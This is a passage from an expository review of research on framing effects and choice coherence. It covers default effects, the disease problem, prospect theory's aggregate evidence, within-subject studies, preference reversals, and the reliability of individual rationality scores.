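The 40 percent who opt in are choosing against the default. By monotonicity, they would also share under the opt-out policy, so they are consistent and prefer sharing. The 35 percent who opt out are choosing against the other default, so they would also refuse under the opt-in policy, and they prefer privacy. That leaves 25 percent who do whatever the default is. Among the 75 percent who are consistent, the share who prefer to share their data is

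0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.53

Random assignment makes the customers who chose against the default in each group representative of all customers who would have chosen against that default, so the calculation works without any customer having faced both policies.

The 25 percent who follow the default might all prefer sharing or all prefer privacy. So the proportion of all customers who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 40 to 65 percent, the two figures the company observed.

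Monotonicity is plausible for defaults. In one model that Goldin and Reck describe, some people consider both options and pick the one they like, while others never look past the default. Nobody in this model would choose an option only when it wasn't the default. But a customer who distrusts the company might refuse whatever it seems to be encouraging. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers, and even a moderate number of them changes the results:

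| Frame-defiers | All switchers | Consistent people | Consistent people who prefer sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 75% | 53% |
| 10% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 30% | 85% | 15% | 67% |
| 35% | 95% | 5% | 100% |

Every row fits the observed 40 and 65 percent. Without monotonicity, the company would know only that at least 53 percent of its consistent customers prefer sharing, and the consistent group could be as small as 5 percent of all customers. A defier opts in under one policy and out under the other, so the formula counts defiers equally as people who prefer sharing and people who prefer privacy. This pulls its result toward 50 percent, which is why 53 percent is a lower limit.

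Without monotonicity, the limits for customers as a whole widen from 40–65 percent to 5–100 percent. A majority could even choose the same option under each frame while most people prefer the other. Suppose 20 percent of customers always share their data, 40 percent share only when they have to opt in, and 40 percent share only when they have to opt out. Then 60 percent share under each policy, but if all the switchers would rather keep their data private, 80 percent of customers prefer privacy.

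For the disease problem, the formula implies that if nobody switches in the unexpected direction, half the students are consistent, and 44 percent of those prefer the sure program. If some students switch that way, the share of consistent students who prefer the sure program is lower. Most of the consistent students therefore prefer the gamble, even though the experiment is best known for the 72 percent who chose the sure program.

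The consistency principle can fail too. Someone who cares too much about the present might refuse to save for retirement under every default and regret it later, so their choices would be consistent across frames but still mistaken. Goldin and Reck say that their method removes only the effect of the frames a researcher has compared.

They apply it to data on 9,887 employees of a company whose pension plan had different defaults at different times. About 49 percent enrolled when they had to sign up, and 86 percent enrolled when they had to opt out. If employees under the two policies were otherwise alike, and nobody defied the default, the default determined the choice of 37 percent. Of the remaining 63 percent, 78 percent preferred to enroll.

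The same may not be true of the 37 percent. Employees who earned more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those who earned less than $20,000, and among consistent employees, the higher earners were also more likely to prefer enrolling. Goldin and Reck estimate that 74 percent of all employees prefer to enroll, assuming that people who follow the default have the same preferences as consistent employees of similar age, pay, race and sex. A model in which people follow the default when little is at stake for them gives 69 percent.

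Averaging over frames doesn't solve the problem. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum in which the wording affects the vote. If officials gave each wording to half the voters, those who follow the wording would split evenly and pull the total toward 50 percent. Suppose 60 percent of voters are consistent, three-quarters of them support the proposal, and everyone else follows the wording. The proposal would get 65 percent of the vote and narrowly miss a two-thirds majority, although 75 percent of the consistent voters support it.

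### Profiles built from several modal choices

The inference so far has concerned one pair of answers, but psychologists usually combine many such pairs when they describe how people make decisions. They say, for example, that people avoid risks when they stand to gain, take risks when they stand to lose, and give too much weight to small probabilities. Even if each tendency holds for a majority, the whole description may fit hardly anyone.

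Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang (2022), in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, test this on the results that Kahneman and Tversky used in 1979 to introduce prospect theory. In one of these, a version of the Allais paradox, 82 percent chose a certain 2,400 over a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But 83 percent preferred a 33 percent chance of 2,500 to a 34 percent chance of 2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66 percent chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so someone who maximizes expected utility should choose the 2,400 option in both problems or in neither.

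For p = 0.82 and q = 0.17, the switching formula implies that between 65 and 99 percent of people broke this rule. The share is 65 percent if the 17 percent who took the 2,400 option in the second problem had all taken the certain 2,400 in the first, and 99 percent if they had all gambled. If the sample percentages are accurate for the population, most people must violate expected utility in this pair of problems, so no mixture of expected-utility maximizers could produce the result.

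Regenwetter and colleagues calculated the same limits for twelve effects in the 1979 paper. Here are five of them:

| Effect | Smallest share of people | Largest share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Allais paradox, the version above | 65% | 99% |
| Allais paradox, another version | 45% | 85% |
| Reflection effect, strongest case | 78% | 94% |
| Reflection effect, weakest case | 23% | 77% |
| Probability weighting | 55% | 89% |

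Eight of the twelve effects have a lower limit above 50 percent, so each of those eight must hold for a majority. At most 77 percent of people can show all twelve, because no more than that show the weakest reflection effect (a reversal of choices when gains become losses). Possibly nobody shows all twelve, because even if every effect were as common as the data allow, the exceptions would add up to 134 percent of the population, which is enough for each person to be an exception to at least one.

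Zero is only a logical limit, and reaching it would require the exceptions to overlap as little as possible. If the same people were the exceptions to every effect, the share showing all twelve would be close to 77 percent. The actual share depends on whether the effects tend to occur together in the same people, which the 1979 percentages don't measure.

Erev, Ert and colleagues counted in 2017 how many individuals showed each of 14 effects. Only 33 percent showed the study's version of the Allais paradox, so at most 33 percent could show all 14. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that many of the correlations between the effects were close to zero. If the effects were independent, fewer than one person in a thousand would show them all. Nilsson and Juslin write that people typically show little more than half of the expected paradoxes, though they give no figures. Their paper, *Replications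 will not help*, is a commentary on a 2020 replication of the 1979 study.

The fourfold pattern, the best-known summary of prospect theory, is shorter and does better. According to this pattern, people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 data, its four parts describe 88, 80, 78 and 87 percent of choices. If we treat these as percentages of people who always choose that way, between 33 and 78 percent of people fit the whole pattern. If the four parts were independent, 48 percent would. Subject 9 in that study took the risky option in 16 percent of the problems with unlikely gains and in none with likely gains, but in 80 percent of those with unlikely losses and in all of those with likely losses. This person's choices depended mainly on whether money was being won or lost, and fit only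 half of the pattern.

Medians have the same weakness as modal choices. Tversky and Kahneman reported a median loss-aversion parameter of 2.25, which popular accounts often describe as losses looming about twice as large as gains. Regenwetter and colleagues invented seven people whose median parameters match all five that Tversky and Kahneman reported, and whose median answers match six of the eight in the loss-aversion study. Three of these people have a loss-aversion parameter below 1, which on its own means they weight losses less than gains. All seven contradict at least one part of the usual description.

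A median occasionally proves something about individuals. In one of the two questions that Regenwetter and colleagues left out, the reported median answer was $149. The equations of the 1992 theory can't produce an answer that low with any parameters in the permitted range. If the median is right, at least half the participants must have violated the equations.

### The reply from defenders of averages

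Regenwetter and colleagues subtitled their paper "Behavioral decision research is a Linda problem!" In the original Linda problem, some participants judged that a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding a characteristic to a description can only reduce the number of people who fit it, and so can adding another effect to a description of how "people" decide.

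Three commentaries objected. According to the reply by Regenwetter and colleagues, Erev and Feigin distinguish between estimating a model separately for each individual and estimating how its parameters are distributed across a population. Erev and Feigin suggest that the population approach does better in prediction tournaments, where researchers compete to forecast new choices.

Regenwetter and colleagues take no position on the tournament results, but they think the scoring could be misleading. They imagine a driving aid with 100 features, of which 98 work almost perfectly. Of the other two, one sends 0.5 percent of drivers the wrong way up a freeway exit ramp, and the other sends a different 0.5 percent onto crowded sidewalks. Nearly 9,999 of every 10,000 predictions are correct, but one driver in 100 has a disaster. Similarly, a theory could score well on total correct predictions even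 if every individual violated it somewhere. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as evidence that a theory describes individuals, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether population models forecast well. A model of how people are distributed doesn't assume that they are all alike.

Scheibehenne objected that data on one person are noisy, so treating individual differences as error and relying on medians should give more reliable predictions. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that a fair die averages 3.5, but nobody will ever roll a 3.5, and the numbers from 1 to 6 are not errors around that average. Similarly, some people drive on the left and others on the right, so the average position, the middle of the road, describes neither group. They also reject the charge that modeling individual differences risks overfitting, because overfitting means fitting noise, and these differences are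 real.

Both sides are right about some cases. If people differ little and answer carelessly, the group median may be a better guess about a person than that person's own few answers. The median may describe nobody if people differ a lot and answer reliably. The die example assumes we already know which differences are real, but researchers usually don't when they have only a handful of choices per person.

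Kellen (2021), in *Behavioral decision research is not a Linda problem*, argues that aggregate effects are a legitimate basis for rejecting an established theory and proposing a new one. This is correct for rejecting a theory of individuals whenever the minimum share of people who violate it is above zero. If at least 65 percent of people violate expected utility in a pair of problems, expected utility doesn't describe everyone. But a theory that explains the majority choice in each problem may not describe any individual. Regenwetter and colleagues also reply that the standard version of prospect theory has become the established view, so it should face the same kind of test.

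Kellen also objected that the calculations ignore response error. In one of the examples in the dispute, Birnbaum had given people ten choices, and the share who chose as his theory predicted ranged from 57 to 94 percent. It follows that at most 57 percent could have matched all ten predictions. But suppose everyone has a 30 percent chance of choosing the option they don't prefer. If a share t of people have the predicted preference, the observed share would be

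0.7t + 0.3(1 − t)

Setting this equal to 0.57 gives t of about 0.68, so up to about 68 percent of people could have all the predicted preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues accept the calculation but call it one-sided, since an error rate of 70 percent would reduce the figure to about a third. This is a weak answer, because a person with that error rate chooses the supposedly worse option more often than the better one, and it is hard to call such a regular choice an error. As Kellen says, correcting for any error rate below 50 percent makes a majority larger.

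His example uses a 30 percent error rate. At that rate, no option could get more than 70 percent of the choices on average, but three of Birnbaum's ten results were higher, and one was 94 percent. To fit that result, an error rate that is the same for everyone and every problem can't be more than about 6 percent, and a 6 percent rate would raise the limit only from 57 to 58 percent. Errors could still matter more if they were common in some problems and rare in others.

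Kellen's last objection is that a study may miss people who would show an effect with slightly different gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues agree, and say that the public should then hear that the effects appear only in the right circumstances.

### When an individual analysis confirms the average

An invalid inference can have a true conclusion. Regenwetter and Robinson's 2017 paper, *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research*, criticizes three common practices: arguing from modal choices, counting how many choices fit a theory across all participants and problems, and counting how many problems show a significant difference in the predicted direction. But when they reanalyzed a well-known finding without these shortcuts, it held up.

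The description–experience gap is the finding that people seem to give rare events too much weight when they read the probabilities in a gamble, but too little when they learn about the gamble by sampling outcomes from it. Some of the early evidence came from choices pooled across people and problems.

Regenwetter and Robinson looked at whole patterns of preference instead. In one data set, some people faced six choice problems by description and others faced them by experience. Six problems in two formats make twelve choices between two options, with 4,096 possible patterns of preference. For each hypothesis about how people weight probabilities, they identified the compatible patterns and allowed different people to have different ones. They then compared each hypothesis with a model that allowed any choice percentages.

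Hertwig and Pleskac, in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap* (2018), summarize the evidence that people overweight rare events when the odds are described to them and underweight them when they learn the odds from experience. This hypothesis was better supported than the unrestricted model by a factor of roughly 300 in one data set, more than 100 in another, and more than 10 in a third. The hypothesis that people overweight rare events equally in both cases did worse than the unrestricted model in the two data sets where the computation finished. The early researchers seem to have been right about the direction of the gap, although their method could have misled them.

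Hertwig and Pleskac praise the analysis but argue that it ignores important differences in what participants see when they learn by sampling. Someone who draws ten outcomes from a gamble with a 5 percent chance of a large prize will probably never see the prize. They may then treat the prize as impossible while giving exactly the right weight to what they saw. An analysis based on the true probabilities would count this as underweighting. The evidence for the gap was weaker in the two studies designed to get people to take larger samples, as one would expect if small samples were part of the cause.

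They also defend simplification. A model flexible enough to capture every fluctuation in a person's past choices may predict that person's future choices badly. Prospect theory came from the modal answers to a few carefully chosen problems, and in their view it remains the leading descriptive theory of risky choice. Regenwetter and Robinson replied in *The construct-behavior gap revisited* (2019) that this barely addresses their main point, which is that confirming a prediction, however often, is no evidence for a theory that doesn't imply it.

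Regenwetter and Robinson have the better argument on that point. We have reason to tolerate bold guesses when a theory that began with a doubtful inference later succeeds, but it has to succeed in tests that it could fail. Hertwig and Pleskac are more convincing about what such a test should include, because two people with the same preferences can choose differently if they have seen different evidence.

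Regenwetter and colleagues note that the majority choice reveals what each person prefers if everyone has the same underlying preference and people differ only in their occasional errors. But a 70 percent majority for one option could come from a population in which everyone prefers it and chooses it 70 percent of the time, or from one in which 70 percent always choose it and 30 percent never do. If each person answers once, the two populations give the same data. If each person answers twice, 42 percent of the first population will change their answer, and nobody in the second will.

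## Studies that test the same person more than once

When each person answers both versions of a problem, researchers can count the people who switch instead of only setting limits on how many do. Several philosophers and psychologists have cited framing effects as evidence that many moral judgments are unreliable, but earlier experiments on moral framing had all shown each person only one version. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such experiments can't give an accurate estimate of how extensive the effects are, so they ran a within-subject study of four types of moral framing.

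In the disease problem, about a quarter of people change their choice when they answer both versions. This figure is probably too low, because people's second answers depend partly on their first.

### The disease problem asked twice

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions about 50 minutes apart. The students did unrelated tasks in between, and the programs had different names in the two versions. These were the results:

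| Pair of answers | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Same option both times | 72% |
| Switched in the expected direction | 21% |
| Switched in the opposite direction | 7% |

LeBoeuf and Shafir note that Frisch in 1993 and Stanovich and West in 1998 found similar proportions.

The 28 percent who switched are far fewer than the minimum of 50 percent that the 1981 experiment implied. One reason is that the Princeton students were less sensitive to the frame. On the first version they saw, 25 percent of students gambled if it described lives saved and 57 percent if it described deaths, a gap of 32 points.

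But even this smaller gap implies that at least 32 percent of students would switch, and that switches in the expected direction would outnumber opposite ones by 32 points. The actual difference was only 14 points, and the shortfall is too large to be chance. Since half the students saw each version first, 14 is the average of the gap in the first answers and the gap in the second answers, so the second gap must have been about −4. The framing effect was large the first time students saw the problem and had disappeared by the second.

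The same thing happened in a study by Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?* They gave both versions to 89 students at Wichita State University, with no delay. Half the students saw the two versions on the same page and half saw them on separate pages, which made no significant difference. The first column below shows the first answers, and the second follows from subtracting these from the totals:

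| Share taking the sure option | When this version came first | When this version came second |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 76% | 48% |
| Deaths | 27% | 40% |

The effect fell from nearly 50 points to about 8. Most students who first read about deaths chose the gamble, and many evidently kept to it when they then read about lives saved. Someone who repeats an answer this way counts as consistent, but might have chosen differently if they had seen the second version first.

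LeBoeuf and Shafir also gave their students a questionnaire measuring "need for cognition", or how much people enjoy effortful thinking. In the disease problem, 79 percent of the high scorers were consistent, compared with 65 percent of the low scorers. But the frame affected the first answers of both groups equally. The high scorers seem to have been better at noticing that the problem had come up before, and the researchers call their consistency "an artifact of sorts".

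Stanovich and West found that people who avoided framing effects had greater cognitive ability. As LeBoeuf and Shafir point out, Stanovich and West counted matching pairs of answers and did not report whether abler people resisted the first frame they saw. If abler people did not resist it, ability may help people match their answers without making them less sensitive to wording.

### Delays, disguises and problems that people don't recognize

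Researchers usually try to stop people from connecting the two versions. Wyszynski and Diederich (2022), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, list common methods such as leaving time between the versions, adding unrelated questions and mixing several problems in random order. They note that framing effects are often smaller in within-subject studies despite these precautions.

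Delaying or disguising the second version of a question may not achieve much. *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018) reports three experiments in which framing effects were measurable without either precaution, and found no convincing evidence that hiding the connection between the versions was worth the effort. This fits the two student samples above, in which the effect nearly vanished from the second answers whether the versions were 50 minutes apart or on the same page. Aczel and colleagues also doubt that the test measures coherence well, because people may not regard the two versions as identical.

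A longer delay might work better. In *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues gave 1,846 people six types of framing problem in two sessions at least 24 hours apart. One problem asked how healthy a dessert lover is. He was described as getting 80 percent of his calories from other foods in one frame, and 20 percent from desserts in the other. Some participants saw one frame of each problem each day, while others saw both frames side by side.

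People were more consistent when they saw the frames side by side. They seem to have answered the first frame as usual and then made the second answer match, rather than thinking more deeply about what they wanted. In a separate study, Lawson and colleagues varied which frame came first on the page. When the gain frame came first, more people took the sure option in both frames.

People with better numerical skills, and people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, were more consistent even when they saw the frames on different days. This could be because they were less sensitive to wording or because they remembered the problem better a day later. Levin and colleagues (2002) left a week between frames and found that need for cognition no longer predicted consistency, which suggests that memory matters. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018)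 describes two experiments, with 190 students and 316 online workers, in which each person saw only one frame and so had no earlier version to remember. None of the measures of thinking style predicted who would choose as the frame suggested.

Sometimes a study doesn't need a delay between two problems because people can't see that they are the same. Lambdin and Shaffer gave their 89 students a pair of lotteries that Tversky and Kahneman had devised in 1986. The player draws a marble, and its color determines the payment. One lottery is better because it pays $45 instead of $30 on one color, loses $10 instead of $15 on another, and is otherwise the same. In this form, 96 percent of the students chose it. The other version describes the same two lotteries but merges colors with the same payment. The better lottery then appears to have one winning color and two losing ones, and the worse lottery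 two winning colors and one losing one. Only 33 percent chose the better lottery in this version.

Because the same students gave both answers, between 63 and 72 percent of them must have chosen the better lottery in one version and the worse lottery in the other. These students violated description invariance and gave up money without gaining anything in return. Students who had already seen the clear version were no more likely to choose the better lottery in the confusing version. These results are stronger evidence than the disease studies that most people can be incoherent.

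Lambdin and Shaffer then showed both versions of each problem to 72 other students and asked them to guess what the researchers were looking for. Even with lenient grading, only 3 percent guessed correctly for the marble lotteries and 32 percent for the disease problem. Lambdin and Shaffer take this as evidence that within-subject designs are less transparent than critics assume. But people who recognize a problem can repeat their answer without guessing the hypothesis, and the second answers to the disease problem suggest that many recognized it.

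### Whether the same people keep switching

The Princeton data suggest that the people who switch on one problem, about a quarter of the total, are not the only incoherent people in the population. The students also answered both versions of a second problem, in which they voted for one of two political candidates. The candidates' policies were the same in both versions, but a different candidate represented the status quo in each. Here 38 percent of the students switched, and 57 percent of those who switched did so in the expected direction.

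Suppose that switching on one problem were unrelated to switching on the other. We can then calculate how many students should switch on neither problem, on one or on both:

| Problems on which a student switched | If unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 43% |
| One | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 11% | 9% |

The observed shares are almost the same as the calculated ones, so switching on the disease problem barely predicts switching on the other. More than half the students switched at least once. With each additional problem, some people who had looked consistent would probably switch, so the share counted as incoherent depends on how many problems researchers use.

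LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that the candidate problem isn't a pure test of framing, because it changes the status quo as well as the description. Still, even two tasks that are more alike seem to influence different people. In one study, 159 young adults in China did a task made up of stories about disease outbreaks and kidnappings, and another made up of gambles in which they could "keep" or "lose" part of a sum of money. Both tasks produced an average framing effect of about 11 points, but among the 151 people with usable data, the correlation between a person's effects in the two tasks was only 0.06.

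That figure may exaggerate how different the tasks are. Each person's effect in the stories was the difference between two percentages, each based on eight choices. Such scores are very noisy, and two noisy scores can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing.

Asking each person more questions reduces the noise. Wyszynski and Diederich report that Mahoney and colleagues gave 184 students five problems in 2011, each with a different disease, number of people and set of odds. Every student answered each problem in both frames, making ten choices. The framing effect was robust, but the results didn't support the prediction that it would depend on a person's attitude to risk or style of thinking.

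Wyszynski and Diederich analyzed far more choices per person, about 380 from each of 43 students. The students gambled in about 60 percent of the problems that described deaths and about 40 percent of those that described survivors. The framing effect was 26 points among the third of students who most enjoyed risk and 17 points among the third who enjoyed it least. All the groups in the analysis showed a clear effect. A frame can make someone somewhat more likely to gamble without determining any one choice, and with this many choices researchers can measure that shift instead of sorting people into switchers and non-switchers. The students had only one or three seconds to decide, so these results may not apply to people who have time to think.

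### People who choose one bet and price the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) and Grether and Plott (1979) asked the same people to choose between bets and to price them. Some people chose the safe bet in a pair but demanded more money for the long shot. Because the same person gave both answers, differences between people can't explain the contradiction.

*Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel, 2021) summarizes the rates found in this literature. Often, in more than half of the cases where people choose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite contradiction is much rarer, and random variation alone doesn't readily explain the difference. Because these rates count choices rather than people, they establish that some individuals are inconsistent but not how many.

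The leading explanation is that asking for an amount of money draws people's attention to the prizes, so they overprice long shots. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this by tracking the eye movements of 59 students in Cologne. Thirty named a selling price for each of 120 bets, and the other 29 ranked the same bets in sets of six, without mentioning money. Everyone then chose between the bets in 60 pairs. The students who named prices looked more at the prizes, relative to the probabilities, than those who ranked the bets. The more a student looked at a long shot while pricing it, the more they tended to overprice it, but the effect was modest.

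Earlier experiments had found that when people rank bets instead of pricing them, the usually rare kind of reversal becomes the more common one. This is good evidence that the method of asking influences the answer, since a general tendency to make mistakes wouldn't change direction with the method. Memory is also less of a problem here than in framing studies, because someone who has just priced 120 bets one at a time probably can't recall the prices well enough to make 60 choices agree with them.

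### Types of people behind the average

Other researchers give each person many choices and ask which theory describes that person best. Santos-Pinto, Bruhin and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes with Mixed Gambles*, offered 109 students in Zurich three sets of ten gambles. Each gamble could win or lose money, and the students could accept or reject each one. The average value of the gambles was the same in all three sets, but the risks were different:

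| Type of gamble | Average number accepted |
|---|---|
| Small chance of a large loss | 3.7 of 10 |
| Even chance of winning or losing | 5.3 of 10 |
| Small chance of a large gain | 6.9 of 10 |

On average, the students avoided gambles with a rare large loss and sought out those with a rare large gain, as prospect theory predicts for people who give rare outcomes too much weight. This pattern is incompatible with everyone maximizing expected utility and making random errors. The researchers then fitted a mixture model, which estimates how common each type of person is and how likely each individual is to belong to each type. The model classified about half the students as expected-utility maximizers, and it assigned almost every student clearly to one type or the other. From the averages alone, a researcher might have concluded that the typical student violates expected utility, even though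 about half of them followed it apart from random errors.

The even split may not hold for people in general. Santos-Pinto and colleagues say that studies of individuals have typically found that some people maximize expected utility but most do not, and that mixture models by Bruhin and colleagues (2010) and Conte and colleagues (2011) gave similar results. The researchers also decide in advance how many types the model may use. Since the model allows for errors, someone can count as an expected-utility maximizer without being perfectly consistent.

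Harrison and Rutström (2009) also used a mixture model, but one that sorts choices rather than people. If such a model attributes half of all choices to expected utility theory, possibly no one in the sample follows the theory consistently, because everyone might follow it only half the time. Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly with those from models that sort people.

Loss aversion varies between people too. Researchers testing theories of gains and losses have usually assumed that everyone gives more weight to losses. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, checked this in two experiments with 1,524 participants in total. About three quarters gave more weight to losses, and about one quarter gave more weight to gains, which the paper calls being "gain-seeking". The paper cites work by Chapman and colleagues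 that put the gain-seeking share at 22 percent on average across several laboratory studies, and as high as 59 percent in the general population.

Neither attitude is incoherent in itself, but ignoring the minority can spoil a test of a theory. In one of the experiments, 500 students said how many tedious transcription tasks they would do for pay. They had a 50 percent chance of earning 20 cents per task. Otherwise, they would get either $20 or nothing, however much they worked. The $20 was more likely than nothing in one condition and less likely in the other. Standard economic theory predicts the same amount of work in both conditions, because the reward for each extra task was the same. The researchers were testing a theory that people compare what they earn with what they expected, which predicts that loss-averse people will work more when they expect more, while gain-seeking people will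 work less.

Loss-averse and gain-seeking people are predicted to respond to expectations in opposite directions, so their responses partly cancel out in a pooled average. Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured each person's loss aversion beforehand and found that more loss-averse people responded more strongly to expectations in both experiments. Gain-seeking participants responded in the opposite direction in one experiment, as predicted, but not in the other. Without the individual measurements, the researchers would have found little or no support for the theory.

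In *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, the broadest survey of how biases are distributed, Stango and Zinman (2020) measured 17 biases in 845 members of a nationally representative American panel and repeated the measurements about three years later. The median person showed 10 of the 17, and only about one person in twenty showed fewer than 6. Being biased in some way is therefore normal, but nobody showed all 17 biases, so a description that combined them would fit no one in the sample.

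Many of these biases, including overconfidence, limited memory and mistakes about probability, can make people wrong without making their choices inconsistent with one another. Three of the 17 concern inconsistent or inferior choices, and none is a framing effect like the one in the disease problem. The median of 10 is therefore a poor guide to how many people break the rules of coherence.

The biases were only weakly correlated, with an average of 0.13 (0.25 within groups of similar biases). People with better cognitive skills tended to be less biased, but they were more likely to be averse to losses and to unknown odds. Education predicted bias poorly, since the most educated people differed more among themselves than they did from the least educated. Stango and Zinman needed eight factors to summarize the biases together with patience, risk aversion, personality and cognitive skills. Their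 results don't support the idea that a single trait makes some people coherent and others incoherent.

### How reliable a person's consistency score is

To compare individuals, researchers need a score for each person that stays about the same when measured again. Economists often get such scores from budget choices. In one task, people repeatedly divide a sum of money between themselves and their best friend. The exchange rate changes each time, so giving up a dollar may give the friend more or less than a dollar. People can be as generous or selfish as they like and still be consistent. But if someone picks one division when a second is available and cheaper, and later picks the second when the first is available and cheaper, no stable preference explains both choices.

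A common score, the critical cost efficiency index, measures how much of the budget a person in effect wastes through such contradictions. Another, the Houtman–Maks index, is based on the largest set of the person's choices that fit together. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined both scores in eight data sets with more than 1,600 participants in total. They define reliability as

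reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from measurement error)

The reliability coefficient is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from real differences between people, and 0 if it all comes from error. By the standard used for these estimates, a value below 0.5 is poor and a value from 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate. The estimates for the efficiency index ranged from about 0.18 to 0.63.

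The low values don't seem to come from people changing over time. Nitsch and colleagues retested 97 of their participants after about five months and found a reliability of 0.51, almost the same as within a single session. Careless slips don't seem to be the main cause either. When the researchers let people revise some of their choices, neither consistency nor reliability improved.

They think the most likely reason is that most people were highly consistent, which left few differences to measure. Suppose each score has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If people's true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 225/(225 + 25), or 0.9. If their true scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the reliability falls to 0.5, even though the measurement is just as precise. So reliability can be low even when everyone in the group is coherent, and low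 reliability doesn't show that the group's average score is wrong.

These data make it hard to rank people by coherence. The group average predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as the person's own previous score did. People's rankings also changed with the format of the task. When 148 people made the same kinds of choices using a diagram, a slider and a list of options, the reliability across the three formats was only about 0.4.

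Low reliability also makes people look more varied than they are. If reliability is 0.5, half the variance in the observed scores is error, and their standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of the true scores. Some of the people with the lowest scores would score closer to the average if they took the test again.

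## When a changed choice is not incoherent

Someone who answers two wordings of a question differently is not necessarily incoherent. They may have no preference between the options, their answer may have changed by chance, or the two wordings may have told them different things.

### Ties and missing preferences

In the disease problem, the gamble saves 200 people on average, the same as the sure program. Someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved has no reason to prefer either program, and can pick one today and the other tomorrow without contradiction. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) agree that any pattern of choices is permissible for such a person.

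A tie explains why someone might switch, but not why most switches go the same way. If tied people chose at random, they would switch equally often in each direction. Among the Princeton students who answered both versions, 21 percent switched in the expected direction and 7 percent in the opposite one. Random choice could therefore account for about 14 of the 28 percentage points of switching, 7 in each direction, but it could not explain any of the 50-point gap in the 1981 experiment.

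People who are indifferent between the two programs may let the wording decide, which would produce one-way switches without any incoherence. This explanation requires many people to be exactly indifferent, and a small change in the numbers would break the tie. If the sure program saved 201 people instead of 200, everyone who cares only about expected lives should choose it under both wordings, so ties could not explain a framing effect that remained.

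McKenzie and colleagues put more weight on incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked. Suppose someone values a hat at between $10 and $20 and has no more precise value in mind. They have no preference between the hat and $14, or between the hat and $15. This isn't because they value the hat and $14 equally, since they would then prefer $15 to the hat.

Preferences can also be incomplete because a person's values conflict. Someone may want to guarantee that some people survive, but also to give everyone a chance. Reading about lives saved might bring the first goal to mind, and reading about deaths might bring up the second. This could explain why most of the switches are in the same direction.

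This defense can excuse almost any inconsistency unless researchers can say in advance which options a person leaves unranked. But it doesn't excuse pairs of choices that leave a person worse off for certain. Suppose someone takes a sure gain of $24 over a 25 percent chance of $100, and then takes a 75 percent chance of losing $100 over a sure loss of $75. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they give a 25 percent chance of winning $24 and a 75 percent chance of losing $76. The two rejected options would have given a 25 percent chance of winning $25 and a 75 percent chance of losing $75, which is a dollar better either way.

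McKenzie and colleagues accept that such pairs are errors and note that Kahneman and Tversky produced them in an experiment, but doubt that they are common outside the laboratory, partly because people tend to stick with arbitrary choices they have already made. That tendency would fit the disease problem, where many people seem to have repeated their first answer when they saw the second wording.

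### Choosing at random

People's answers also vary when the question stays the same. Someone who chooses the sure program 70 percent of the time, whatever the wording, will still give different answers to the two wordings in a within-subject experiment 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

Economists model such variation in two main ways. In error models, a person has one fixed preference but sometimes fails to act on it, perhaps through inattention. In random-preference models, a person has several rankings and uses one each time, so no answer is a mistake. Under either model, a switch does not show that the person's preference depends on the wording.

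To find out how much switching chance would produce, researchers can ask the same wording twice. Let p be one person's probability of taking the sure option when reading about lives saved, and q the probability when reading about deaths. If the person's answers are independent, they will differ this often:

| Wordings | Probability of different answers |
|---|---|
| Lives saved twice | 2p(1 − p) |
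| Deaths twice | 2q(1 − q) |
| One of each | p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) |

The average of the first two rows is the baseline. Subtracting it from the third row gives the extra switching that comes from the change of wording:

extra switching = (p − q)²

This number is small unless the wording has a large effect, because it is a square. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, the baseline is 46 percent and the switching rate between wordings is 50 percent, so a 20-point framing effect adds only 4 points of switching.

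The direction of the switches is more informative. In the same example, the person switches in the expected direction 35 percent of the time and in the opposite direction 15 percent. The difference is p − q, the full 20 points.

The direction of the switches is also the best argument that framing effects are not due to chance. Chance could easily explain why 28 percent of the Princeton students switched, since that would happen if everyone chose their usual option 83 percent of the time. But variation unrelated to the wording should not make switches in one direction three times as common as switches in the other.

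Memory can distort the baseline too. People are more likely to recognize a problem that researchers repeat word for word, which would make the baseline too low and the effect of the wording look too large.

### Whether preference reversals are noise

When people choose between bets and also price them, chance can favor one direction. Consider an example adapted from *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* A person is in one of two moods, each half the time, and values two bets as follows:

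| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Bold mood | £4 | £3 |
| Cautious mood | £2 | £1 |

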